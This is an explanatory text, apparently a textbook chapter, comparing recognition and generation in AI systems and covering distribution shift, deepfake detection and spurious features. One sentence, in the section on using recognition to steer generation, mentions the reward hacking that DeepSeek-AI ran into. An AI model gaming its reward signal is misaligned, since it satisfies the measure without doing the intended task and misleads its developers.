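The tasks that people find hardest are not always the hardest for these systems. Grother's comparison of people and software shows that the ability to search a gallery of millions of strangers does not guarantee the ability to recognise a close friend, although a person who could do the first would surely manage the second. Software is far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the person is tired, untrained or short of time. People can remember roughly 5,000 faces, while software can search a gallery of any size given enough computers.

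People may still do better than software with faces they know well, and with twins and siblings when the pictures are good enough. They can rule out a match by spotting one small feature that appears in only one of the photographs. Face recognition software often scores identical twins as if they were the same person. About 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins, so this problem is rare at airports but persistent for families with identical twins who unlock their phones with face recognition.

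Image generation that works well for one purpose can cause failures elsewhere. Grother warns that public image generators now make high-quality portraits of people who do not exist, which criminals can use for false identities. A related technique, morphing, blends two people's faces into one picture that resembles both. An accomplice can submit the picture with a passport application, and the other person can then try to travel on the passport.

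Software can detect morphed photographs if its training data included examples from the same morphing tool, but Grother reports that this ability does not carry over to new tools. Border officers can also take a live photograph of the traveller. Software can then compare the two faces instead of looking for traces of a particular tool, and this approach works better on unfamiliar morphs.

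## Can a system recognise what it can generate?

People who can write a good summary of an article can nearly always pick a good one from a list. This isn't guaranteed for generators, because they are pretrained directly to produce text or pictures and only indirectly to judge them. Early tests suggested that generators were much worse at recognition than at generation. Later tests found that some image and video generators contain a lot of information useful for recognition, although it can be difficult to extract.

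### The Generative AI Paradox

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that generators learn to produce expert-like output without a matching ability to understand it. The comparison is with people. With g for performance at generating, u for performance at understanding and ε for a sizeable margin, the hypothesis for a given task is

if g(human) = g(model), then u(human) − u(model) > ε

A model can therefore be better at recognising than at generating and still fit the hypothesis, as long as a person who generates equally well would recognise better than the model does.

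The researchers tested understanding in two ways. In the selective test, the model had to choose the right answer from several candidates on a task it could also answer freely. In the interrogative test, it had to answer questions about its own output. GPT-4, for example, wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design.

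On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at generating answers and worse at choosing them. On 7 of the 13, this was true of both models. How well models chose depended heavily on how difficult the wrong candidates were. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of an article, it scored 100% against summaries on unrelated topics but 19% against subtly wrong ones. People stayed consistently accurate. OpenCLIP, which matches images with captions, fell from 100% to about 69% in a similar comparison.

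For part of the comparison with humans, the researchers assumed that people can answer simple questions about their own writing and that an average person could not match the image generator. In the image tests, Midjourney made the pictures, but OpenCLIP and other recognisers judged them, so the results can't show what Midjourney itself could recognise. The language tests used the same models for both abilities, but developers have long since replaced those models.

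### Later tests of models that do both

Research on language models more often assumes the opposite, that a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) calls the 2023 result an inversion of this pattern. In its experiments with invented facts, models were consistently better at checking than at generating, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. It adds that the 2023 tests used a different class of task, so the two findings are compatible. One plausible reason for the difference is that a model writing a summary can keep to points it is likely to get right, whereas rejecting a subtly wrong summary means checking every detail against the article. Checking a single fact may only require recognising a name that the model could not recall.

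Unified multimodal models, which can both read and produce text and images, allow a cleaner comparison of understanding and generation than the separate image models of 2023. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tested nine such models on questions that could be answered in words or with a picture, and found a gap between the two kinds of answer across different designs. *GIR-Bench* (2025) reports that understanding is ahead of generation in these models, which often have the knowledge a picture requires but fail to use it when generating the picture. Many of them join a capable language model to a separate image generator through a narrow connection, which may keep the language model's reasoning from reaching the image generator.

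### Asking a video generator to draw the answer

Generative classifiers use a generator to recognise images by comparing how well each candidate label explains an image. A more direct method is to ask the generator to draw the answer. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Veo 3, Google's video generator, in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave it a photograph as the first frame and a written instruction, such as to turn all edges into black outlines and let the objects fade away, then scored frames of the resulting eight-second video. The tests were zero-shot, meaning that they did not train the model for any of the tasks.

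On edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77, against 0.90 for the best specialised model. For segmentation, which means marking the region each object occupies, the usual score is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area shared by the drawn and true regions / area covered by either

Suppose the true region is a square 100 pixels wide, and a model draws the same square 20 pixels too far to the right. The two squares share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Veo 3 averaged 0.74 on 50 easy photographs that each contained one to three large objects, again scoring below a specialist model.

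Both of Veo 3's scores are for the best of ten videos, and the segmentation score is also for the best frame. Picking the best requires knowing the right answer, which an ordinary user does not, so the scores overstate how well a single attempt would do. Yet Wiedemer and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the model's ability, because another prompt might have done better. Asking for a green background instead of a white one raised the segmentation score from 0.66 to 0.74. When the task was to complete random symmetrical patterns, the best and worst prompts differed by 64 percentage points.

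Veo 3 also comes with a language model that rewrites prompts, and the researchers think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles in their tests. For mazes and some other key tasks, they checked that a language model alone could not reliably find the solution from the image.

### Vision Banana

In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) gave Nano Banana Pro, one of Google's image generators, a small amount of extra training to make its drawn answers easier to decode. They mixed a very low proportion of recognition tasks into its original training data. The resulting model, Vision Banana, outputs every answer as a colour-coded image.

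For segmentation, the prompt assigns a colour to each category, and the model paints the scene in those colours. A program then gives each pixel the category with the nearest colour, so small errors in colour don't change the result. For example, if road is pure red (255, 0, 0) and car is pure blue (0, 0, 255), a pixel painted (240, 20, 10) is 27 away from red and 344 away from blue, so it counts as road.

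For depth, the colour has to encode a distance. The researchers first convert a distance of d metres into a number between 0 and 1. With their settings, the formula simplifies to

f = 1 − 1 / (1 + d/10)²

Two metres becomes 0.31, ten metres 0.75 and fifty metres 0.97, so nearby distances, where precision usually matters most, take up most of the scale. Each value of f maps to one colour on a path from black to white through several bright colours. A program can reverse both steps to recover the distance in metres. In a phone photograph taken near a temple in Kyoto, the decoded distance to one point was 13.7 metres, compared with 12.9 metres on Google Maps.

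The main segmentation test was Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 19 categories. Scores are given as mIoU, the average IoU across categories, out of 100. Vision Banana scored 69.9 and SAM 3, a specialised segmentation model, scored 65.2. Neither had trained on Cityscapes. SegMan-L, which had, scored 84.2. Light tuning therefore made an image generator competitive with a specialist on unfamiliar data, but it still scored about 14 points below a model trained on the dataset. The tuning did little harm to image generation. Human raters preferred Vision Banana's new images to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5% of the time, and its edited images 47.8% of the time.

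Some of Vision Banana's other results depended on a second model. In a test with indirect descriptions of objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that can also read images, first simplified each description. Together, Vision Banana and Gemini scored 79.3, against 77.0 for SAM 3 with the same Gemini model, so the comparison is fair, but the score does not measure Vision Banana alone. In another test, where many of the named objects were absent, a smaller Gemini model decided whether there was anything to segment. The Cityscapes result did not depend on Gemini.

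It is also hard to tell how much recognition the tuning added. Google's own models labelled the photographs used for segmentation, so Vision Banana may have learned some of its recognition ability from them. A very low proportion of a huge training mixture can still be many examples, and the paper does not give the number. Outsiders can't run their own tests because the model is not publicly accessible (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026, *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*).

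### PROBEGEN

Di and colleagues built a benchmark, PROBEGEN, to test image generators with prompts alone. They compared 20 models, including specialists and chatbots that read images, on 500 images from each of 11 public datasets. For segmentation, they prompted the generators to show the target in white and everything else in black. For depth, they requested a grey image in which closer points are brighter, and for counting, they requested a red dot on every object of a given kind. The same fixed programs converted every generator's pictures into measurements.

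In the table, gIoU is the IoU averaged over images and expressed out of 100.

| Test | Best specialist | Best image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, ordinary photographs (gIoU) | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Segmentation, paintings (gIoU) | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| Segmentation, manga (gIoU) | 18.0 | 55.9 |
| Depth error, indoor photographs (lower is better) | 4.5% | 5.6% |

Specialists did best on familiar kinds of image. The one that scored 79.4 had trained on that dataset, but another reached 76.1. Specialists can also be far faster. The most accurate depth specialist on the indoor photographs processed 828 images a minute, compared with one to a few for the generators. On manga (Japanese comics), the best generator scored three times as high as the best specialist, but its score of 55.9 still means large errors.

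Di and colleagues conclude that generators are often more robust when the kind of image changes, but their evidence comes mostly from one family, the two Nano Banana models. These scored about 55 on manga, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 28.4. The other three generators that produced usable masks scored between 9.2 and 13.9, below the best specialist. On paintings, only the Nano Banana models beat the best specialist. Training a model to generate images is evidently not enough to make it robust to such changes.

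The systems ranked differently on counting. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which outputs only a number, was off by 4.4 objects on average, compared with 7.3 for the best generator and 16.7 for the specialist counting model. The generators made fewer very large errors than the chatbots, perhaps because the generators had to mark each object separately.

Some models failed on whole tasks, mainly by redrawing the scene or ignoring the instruction. Earlier versions of GPT-Image produced output in the right format but moved objects or invented details, including new designs on bottle caps. A mask of the right object in the wrong place loses much of its score, as the shifted square does. Seedream 4.5, an image generator from ByteDance, returned a stylised or almost unchanged copy of the photograph instead of a mask. Three unified models did much the same on every task, so building recognition and generation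 into one model does not by itself let a user prompt it for a mask or a depth map.

Clearer prompts helped with the second problem. On a sample of 100 images, the newer Seedream 5.0 scored 8.0 when the prompt only named the object to segment, and 40.1 when it also asked for the object in white and the rest in black. GPT-Image-2 rose from 24.6 to 52.5. Nano Banana 2 scored about 77 with either prompt.

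### Information, access and reliable use

These findings are easier to reconcile if we ask separately whether a model contains the information a task needs, whether a prompt can draw it out, and whether the output is right often enough to rely on. A correct answer that is not luck shows that the model had the information and the prompt drew it out. A wrong answer may mean that the information is missing, or that the model used the wrong colours or moved the object.

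*Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (Liu, Lin and Chen, 2026) tested three publicly available image editors without tuning them. The best scored 25.7 mIoU on Cityscapes, far below Vision Banana's 69.9, even though each prompt listed only the categories present in the image. Some of the errors were regions with the right outline but the wrong colour. Merging the 19 categories into seven raised the score to 49.5.

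The editors did much better at estimating surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face. One of them, FireRed-Image-Edit, had an average error of 17.7 degrees on indoor photographs, about the same as Vision Banana's 17.8. Another, LongCat-Image-Edit, was off by 67.9 degrees, often because it drew a stylised picture instead. Di and colleagues found that no generator they tested could do this task reliably, including Qwen, an editor that had done fairly well in Liu and colleagues' tests. The results may differ partly because of how the colours were read as directions. Liu and colleagues tried 48 ways of reading them and kept the one that worked best on five images. Di and colleagues prescribed a single colour code, so an accurate drawing in a different code would have failed their test.

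The two teams also measured Qwen's depth estimates on the same collection of indoor photographs. Liu and colleagues found an average error of 17.6%, and Di and colleagues found 5.6%. Both tested the same version of the model, so the threefold difference must come from how they prompted it, which images they used and how they converted its pictures into distances.

Another comparison suggests that much of Vision Banana's ability existed before the tuning. On a test of segmenting objects from written descriptions, Nano Banana Pro scored 67.1 with prompts alone, and Vision Banana scored 73.8. The gap is only approximate because the two scores come from different prompts and numbers of images. For surface normals, Di and colleagues got nothing usable from Nano Banana, so the tuning may have taught the model the format, the task itself or both.

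Similarly, GPT-4's 19% on difficult summaries can be read as good evidence that nobody should have relied on it to pick the right summary, but weak evidence that it lacked the information to do so. The 2023 hypothesis is better supported as a claim about how reliably generators can be used than about what information they contain.

### Could undisclosed training data explain the results?

In these studies, "zero-shot" means only that the testers did not train the model themselves. Its developers may already have trained it on the same task. According to Di and colleagues, Qwen's developers wrote in their technical report that they trained it on examples of depth estimation. Qwen's 5.6% depth error, the lowest of any generator in PROBEGEN, is therefore weak evidence that learning to make pictures also teaches a model about distance. The best generator without known depth training had an error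 of 11.2%. Liu and colleagues write that none of their three editors received depth supervision, which is wrong for Qwen if the technical report is accurate.

Nobody outside the company can check what a commercial generator such as Nano Banana was trained on. Gabeur and colleagues state that Vision Banana was not trained on the benchmarks' training sets, but this does not rule out training on other masks and depth maps. Published papers and websites contain many such images, and a generator trained on pictures from the web could have learned from them.

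The manga result is harder to explain in this way. Di and colleagues argue that masks of manga drawings can make up only a tiny part of any plausible training data. But a generator could have learned to draw masks from labelled photographs, and what manga characters look like from ordinary manga pages. Combining the two would be real generalisation, but it would not show that training on image generation alone is enough. To test that, researchers would have to train a generator on data known to contain no masks or depth maps, which none of these studies did. The question matters less to buyers, who mainly need to know whether the finished system works on their own images.

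### Using recognition to steer generation

Recognition can also improve generation. In a diffusion model, a classifier can guide each step of removing noise. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and then the slope with respect to the image x gives

slope of ln p(x | y) = slope of ln p(x) + slope of ln p(y | x)

The term for p(y) disappears because it does not depend on the image. The diffusion model supplies the first slope on the right-hand side, and a classifier trained on noisy images supplies the second. If y is "dog", each step makes the image more plausible as a picture and more recognisable as a dog.

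A checker can also filter finished outputs. Suppose a language model answers 30% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Of 100 answers, the checker accepts 24 right and 14 wrong, so 63% of the accepted answers are right. The generator and the checker can be the same model. In *Understanding-in-Generation* (2025), a unified model examines its own first image, finds faults such as a cup in the wrong position relative to a woman, and uses them to guide the next version.

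Reward models steer generators in a similar way during post-training, with the risk of reward hacking that DeepSeek-AI ran into.

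## What happens when the data change?

The guarantees for learning from examples assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. In practice, hospitals replace their scanners, diseases become rarer, and companies release new image generators. How much accuracy a system loses, and what its operators can do about it, depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

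### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input and y its right answer. The probability of meeting the two together can be written in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. This happens, for example, when a laboratory changes its stain and its slides come out pinker.

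In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. Some answers become more or less common, but the cases with each answer look the same as before. For example, doctors might develop a test in a specialist clinic and then use it to screen the general population.

In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. After an election, a chatbot trained on older text may give the wrong name when someone asks who the prime minister is.

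Many real changes combine more than one kind of shift. A new image generator changes what fake photographs look like but not authentic ones, so p(x | y) changes only for the fake label.

### The same test in a clinic and in a screening programme

Label shift can make a test far less useful even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose both are 90%. Among 1,000 clinic patients, half of whom have the disease, the test correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 50, so 90% of its positive results are right. Among 1,000 people in a screening programme, ten of whom have the disease, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags 99. Only 9 of the 108 positive results, or about 8%, are right. With π for the prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, the general formula is

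share of positive results that are right = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the test is right for about 90% of people in both settings. In the screening programme, simply labelling everyone healthy would be right for about 99% of people.

Label shift is also the easiest kind to correct if someone knows the new prevalence. Suppose a system trained on the clinic's patients gives someone in the screening programme a 90% probability of disease, or odds of 9 to 1. The odds for a random person were 1 to 1 in the clinic and are 1 to 99 in the screening programme. Multiplying 9 by 1/99 gives corrected odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of 8.3%.

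Operators can estimate the prevalence π without labels. If the test flags a share q of the people screened, then q = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = (q − 0.1)/0.8. If the test flags 10.8% of people, the estimated prevalence is 1%. But with 1,000 people, chance typically moves this estimate by about 1.2 percentage points, which is more than the prevalence. The method also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, which nobody can check without labels.

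### The Ben-David bound

For shifts in general, the best-known guarantee is the Ben-David bound. In words, a rule's error on new data is at most its error on old data, plus a distance between the two distributions, plus the best joint error:

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½·d(old, new) + λ

Here h is the rule. The best joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single rule in the class can achieve. The distance term, ½·d, is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on old data and how often they disagree on new data.

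The proof is short when there are two possible labels. Let h* be the rule that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a new case, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. The error of h on new data is therefore at most the error of h* on new data plus the rate at which the two rules disagree on new data. That disagreement rate exceeds the rate on old data by at most ½·d. On old data, the rules disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. Adding these limits gives the bound.

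The bound rarely yields a usable number. Suppose every slide from a new hospital is pinker than every slide in the training data. A flexible class of networks contains two rules that give the same answers on all ordinary slides and different answers on all the pinker ones. The distance term is then 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate, even for a classifier whose output doesn't depend on colour. Calculating λ requires labels from the new hospital, and anyone with enough of those can measure the error directly.

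A related bound is more useful for understanding what additional data can achieve. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, considers a rule learned from n old examples and limits how much worse it does on new data than the best rule in its class:

extra error ≤ 2C·√(VC/n) + 2 × (change in p(y | x)) + 2 × (change in p(x))

C is a constant and VC is the VC dimension. Only the first term falls as n grows, so more data from the old source do not reduce the two terms that come from the shift.

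### From ImageNet-V2 to CLIP

Theory gave no usable figure for the losses, so researchers measured them. Much of this work used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by almost the same procedure as the original. According to *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), the two test sets should in theory not have differed, yet models did worse on the new photographs.

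The losses followed a pattern. Models that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, and plotting one accuracy against the other gave nearly a straight line. Researchers later found similar lines for several other shifts and called the pattern "accuracy on the line". It meant that most apparent progress in robustness was just progress in ordinary accuracy. To separate the two, researchers defined effective robustness:

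effective robustness = accuracy on new data − accuracy on new data that the line predicts from accuracy on old data

Suppose the line is new accuracy = 1.1 × old accuracy − 20 points. A model that gets 80% on old data should get 68% on new data. If it gets 75%, its effective robustness is 7 points. A model that gets 90% on old data and 79% on new data is more accurate on both, but its effective robustness is zero.

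CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to match images from the web with their captions, lay well above the line on several tests. It did much better on sketches, paintings and unusual photographs than models with similar accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP may have learned to cope with unfamiliar images, or sketches and paintings may have been common in its training data and therefore new only to the models trained on ImageNet. Li, Klein and colleagues cite research that supports the second explanation. It found that test sets with a different image style overlap with LAION-400M, a public collection of web images.

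### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues created artificial images of kinds that were probably absent from the training data of web-trained models. They applied six distortions, each at five strengths, to photographs from 16 categories. One distortion replaces every tile of the picture with a different photograph of similar colour. Another covers the object with small patches cut from other images, which hide about 92% of the object at the highest strength.

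The researchers tested 58 vision models and 19 people. Each person saw 600 images, for a total of 11,400 trials. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the person then had two seconds to choose a category. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

| Distortion | Best model overall | Best human score | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other photographs | 48.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
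| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Digital glitches | 70.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 97.2% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Average | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the 55.2% must combine several people's best results, which makes it a demanding standard. One model still beat it by 12 percentage points.

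This result counts against the view that web-scale training helped only by covering more kinds of image. If models did well only on kinds of image they had seen, they should have done badly on LAION-C, because its distortions are artificial and unlike most web images. Its Fréchet inception distance from web images is about 70, compared with about 40 for an older benchmark of blur and noise. The evidence is indirect because nobody has searched every model's training data for similar pictures, but training on these exact distortions is unlikely to explain the 67.5% result.

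The result also does not show that web data made the models robust. Two models of the same basic size scored 85.4% and 85.5% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on LAION-C the one pretrained on web images scored 36.4% and the one trained on curated ImageNet data scored 47.1%. The models also divide pictures into patches of different sizes, so data are not the only difference between them, but web-scale pretraining was clearly not enough to make a model robust. The researchers suggest that some models cope with hidden objects because they learned partly by filling in missing parts of images. Others may take a shortcut by recognising the visible background instead of the object.

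Coverage still matters a great deal. Training one of the larger models on 336,000 images with the same six distortions raised its score from 57% to more than 85%. The evidence suggests that large vision models have gained some real ability to handle unfamiliar images, but that they do much better still on changes they have trained on. When a commercial model's training data are undisclosed, a high score on an old robustness test can't show whether the model can handle unfamiliar images or has trained on the tested changes.

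### Pathology slides from another hospital

Pathology foundation models turn small images of stained tissue into lists of numbers, which a hospital can use to train a classifier with relatively few labels. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) trained such classifiers on one hospital's images and tested them on images from the same hospital or a different one. They also tried adapting the models with unlabelled images from the second hospital. They scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each task's two cancer types.

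| Model and task | Same hospital | Different hospital | Different hospital, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI, lung cancer type | 82.7% | 78.8% | 84.9% |
| UNI, kidney cancer type | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.5% |
| CONCH-v1.5, lung cancer type | 80.5% | 76.2% | 84.3% |
| CONCH-v1.5, kidney cancer type | 93.2% | 86.0% | 96.9% |

The losses of 3.5 to 7.2 points look small, but the last one means that the error rate doubled, from about 7% to 14%.

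Adaptation combined two losses. One was cross-entropy on the labelled images from the first hospital. The other penalised differences between the two hospitals' lists of numbers within each cancer type, using the classifier's own predictions as labels for the second hospital's images, which had none. In the Ben-David bound, this reduces the distance between the two hospitals' data, but it can raise the best joint error if wrong predictions cause one cancer type to be matched with the other. In these tests, adaptation improved results for 93% of the combinations of hospitals.

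Bigger models do not seem to solve the problem. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve pathology models by AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). When each group of similar images was kept entirely in either the training data or the test data, average AUC was 0.02 to 0.23 lower than with an ordinary split, depending on the dataset. In the worst-affected dataset, the ordinary split had put images from the same patients in both the training and test data, so part of that fall corrects an inflated score. Robustness stopped improving with model size at around 600 million parameters. A clustering program formed the groups, so the differences between them may not resemble those between real hospitals.

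Training that targets the differences between hospitals seems more promising. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Its robustness index measures whether images that a model treats as similar share their biology or only their hospital. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training raised this index for every model, by 0.048 to 0.366, but neighbouring images predicted the class slightly less well. The index does not count wrong diagnoses, so it can supplement tests of accuracy but not replace them.

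Accuracy does not always fall sharply when the data change. According to *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model*, a system that predicts brain tumour subtypes kept its accuracy on 1,796 slides from outside institutions on four continents. Its first choice was right for 68% of the slides, and the right answer was among its first three choices for 84%.

### Robots in altered simulations

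A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies on simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Under normal conditions, the policies succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of attempts. When the researchers changed something before the attempt, such as the camera or the position of an object, success fell to between 33.9% and 71.2%. When they made changes during the attempt, it fell to between 35.3% and 81.8%.

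Some failures suggest that the policies had learned a routine that fitted the original scene. They kept reaching for the soup after the researchers had removed it, and moved in nearly the same way when meaningless tokens replaced the instruction. Success rates under normal conditions were also a poor guide to which policy would handle changes best. FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 under normal conditions (97.8% against 93.3%) but less often when conditions changed during the attempt (70.1% against 73.8%).

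Combined changes did much more damage. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 69.6% of the time under one change and 94.2% under another. If the two had caused failures independently, it should have succeeded about 66% of the time with both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Four other policies succeeded between 9.2% and 12.9% of the time. These rates are all close to one in eight, and there were eight test tasks, so the combination may have made seven of the tasks almost impossible for any policy. The finding needs checking before anyone treats it as a general rule about robots. Simulated changes may also be easier or harder than those in a real kitchen or warehouse.

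### Deepfake detectors and new generators

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that someone has generated or altered with AI to look or sound real. Deepfake detectors are recognition systems whose training data go out of date quickly, because developers keep replacing the generators that make deepfakes.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media and a detection service flagged in 2024. Publicly available detectors had AUCs close to 1 on older benchmarks. On the new material, their AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, leaving many at chance level. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy. People often submitted items because they could not tell whether they were real, so the collection is probably harder to classify than what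 circulates in general.

The detectors' design and training also affected the result. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) raised an existing simple method's score on the images from 63% to 81%, one point below the best commercial system. About 61% of these images are fake, so answering "fake" every time would have scored almost as well as the original method.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tracked detectors' performance over time on about 21,700 images from posts on X, half of them AI-generated. One specialised detector, RINE, caught 74.7% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025. Its false alarms stayed roughly level, a pattern one would expect if only the fakes had changed. The performance of general chatbots that read images declined less. The most accurate of them, GPT-5-mini, caught 55% of the fakes overall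 and wrongly flagged 15% of the authentic images. At those rates, on a feed where 1% of images are AI-generated, fewer than 4% of the images it flagged would be fakes.

Other tests had similar results. In *SynthForensics* (2026), existing detectors had average AUCs between 59.1% and 82.3% on synthetic videos of people. *Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (2026) reports that every detector it tested caught fewer than half of the fake faces from eight recent generators, and calls this no better than guessing. But that test contained only fakes, so it could not measure how often the detectors mislabelled real faces as fake. Without that false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether a detector was guessing or had a high threshold for labelling a face fake.

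Newer detectors do much better on generators they were not trained on. The detector in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) had an average AUC of 93.4% on 14 generators released after December 2024, and *TwinD* (2026) reports between 91.4% and 97.4% on four commercial video generators. Both sets of developers tested their own detector, and neither result shows how well it would do on social media. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple changes to picture quality defeated most public detectors, and uploading a picture to a social network often changes its quality.

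The evidence better supports the claim that detectors lose sensitivity when nobody updates them than the stronger claim that they inevitably fail on new generators. To measure this loss, *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) recommends training a detector on older generators and testing it on ones released later. Leaving out generators at random makes the test easier, because some generators in the training data may be newer than those in the test.

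### What each remedy needs to know in advance

Broader training data help if developers can guess what will change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* gave the robot policy π0.5 extra training on five kinds of change and tested it on other tasks. Its average success rate under those changes rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two-thirds of that gain came from one kind of change, obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a changed camera, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. A different policy without such training succeeded 57.1% of the time with a changed camera, so training on examples of a change is not always the best way to prepare for it.

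Developers who do not know which hospital will use a classifier can train it on several hospitals and penalise differences between them. This assumes that the next hospital will differ from the others in similar ways. When Vardi and colleagues used this approach with four hospitals, UNI's accuracy on lung cancer types at unseen hospitals rose from 81.6% to 83.8%. Converting the colours of new slides to match a reference slide needs even less information but was unreliable. One common method raised UNI's score on kidney cancer by 1.9 points and lowered its score on lung cancer by 2.7 points.

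Adaptation needs unlabelled cases from the new source, so it can't begin until that source is known. It also works best when the label frequencies are similar at the old and new sources. In the main tests, the two cancer types were equally common at both hospitals. With a 70 to 30 split at the new hospital, UNI's gain on lung cancer fell from 6.0 points to 1.7. The split for a rare disease would be far more uneven.

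*Harnessing CLIP and DINO* found that deepfake detectors can adapt to a new generator from a few labelled examples of its output. However, someone first has to notice the generator and collect the examples. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) avoids this by modelling only real videos and flagging whatever looks statistically unusual. This method needs real videos that resemble those it will be used on, so a new kind of phone camera could cause errors even though a new generator would not.

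The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists retrieval among the remedies for language models. The software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so a chatbot can name the new prime minister without further training. Somebody still has to keep the documents up to date, and the software has to find the right one.

Monitoring requires a signal that the data have changed, but not a prediction of how they will change. Without any labels, hospitals can compare the colours of new slides with those of the training slides, or track the share of positive results. These checks can raise an alarm over a harmless change of stain, and they can't detect a pure concept shift, in which the inputs look exactly as before. A system's confidence is another possible signal, but it may be unreliable when the data change. In the robot tests, pausing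 after a disturbance raised the success rate by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies and lowered it by 16 points for the other. The simulator supplied the time of the disturbance, which a real robot would have to detect.

Checking accuracy directly requires new labels, which in medicine can take months to arrive. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that models trained on historical data may degrade unnoticed as devices and disease prevalence change, and calls for separate results from each site. Small samples cause further delay. If a system was right 90% of the time and a hospital labels 100 new cases a month, chance alone typically moves the monthly figure by about 3 points, so a fall to 85% could easily go unnoticed for several months.

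## Why do systems rely on the wrong cues?

A system often loses accuracy on new data because it learned a cue that went with the right answer in the training data but did not determine it. Researchers call such a cue a spurious feature, and a rule that relies on it a shortcut. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early case from 2018, in which pneumonia detectors may have relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays. Hospitals mark their X-rays differently, so a token can reveal which hospital took the picture, and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others. In another early case, a classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright mark that appeared on many of the horse pictures in its training data.

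### How a background becomes a rule

Suppose 1,000 training pictures show equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of them. In the test pictures, it matches in only half.

| Bird and background | Training pictures | Test pictures | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 250 | Right |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 250 | Right |
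| Waterbird on land | 25 | 250 | Wrong |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 250 | Wrong |

A rule that uses only the background gets 95% of the training pictures right and 50% of the test pictures. If the network also memorises the 50 exceptions, its training accuracy rises to 100% but its test accuracy stays at 50%. A rule that uses the bird's shape is right 90% of the time on both sets, whatever the background. The shape rule therefore has the lowest training accuracy of the three but the highest test accuracy. Researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that a classifier handles worst. This is 0% for the background rule, with or without memorisation, and 90% for the shape rule.

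Gradient descent can end at the background rule even if the bird is easy to see. With cross-entropy and two labels, each picture pushes the network's score towards the right answer with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that answer. At the start, p is about 0.5 everywhere, so the 1,000 pictures push with a total strength of 500. Suppose the network learns the background first. The best it can do with the background alone is to give the matching label a probability of 0.95, and the total becomes

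950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 95

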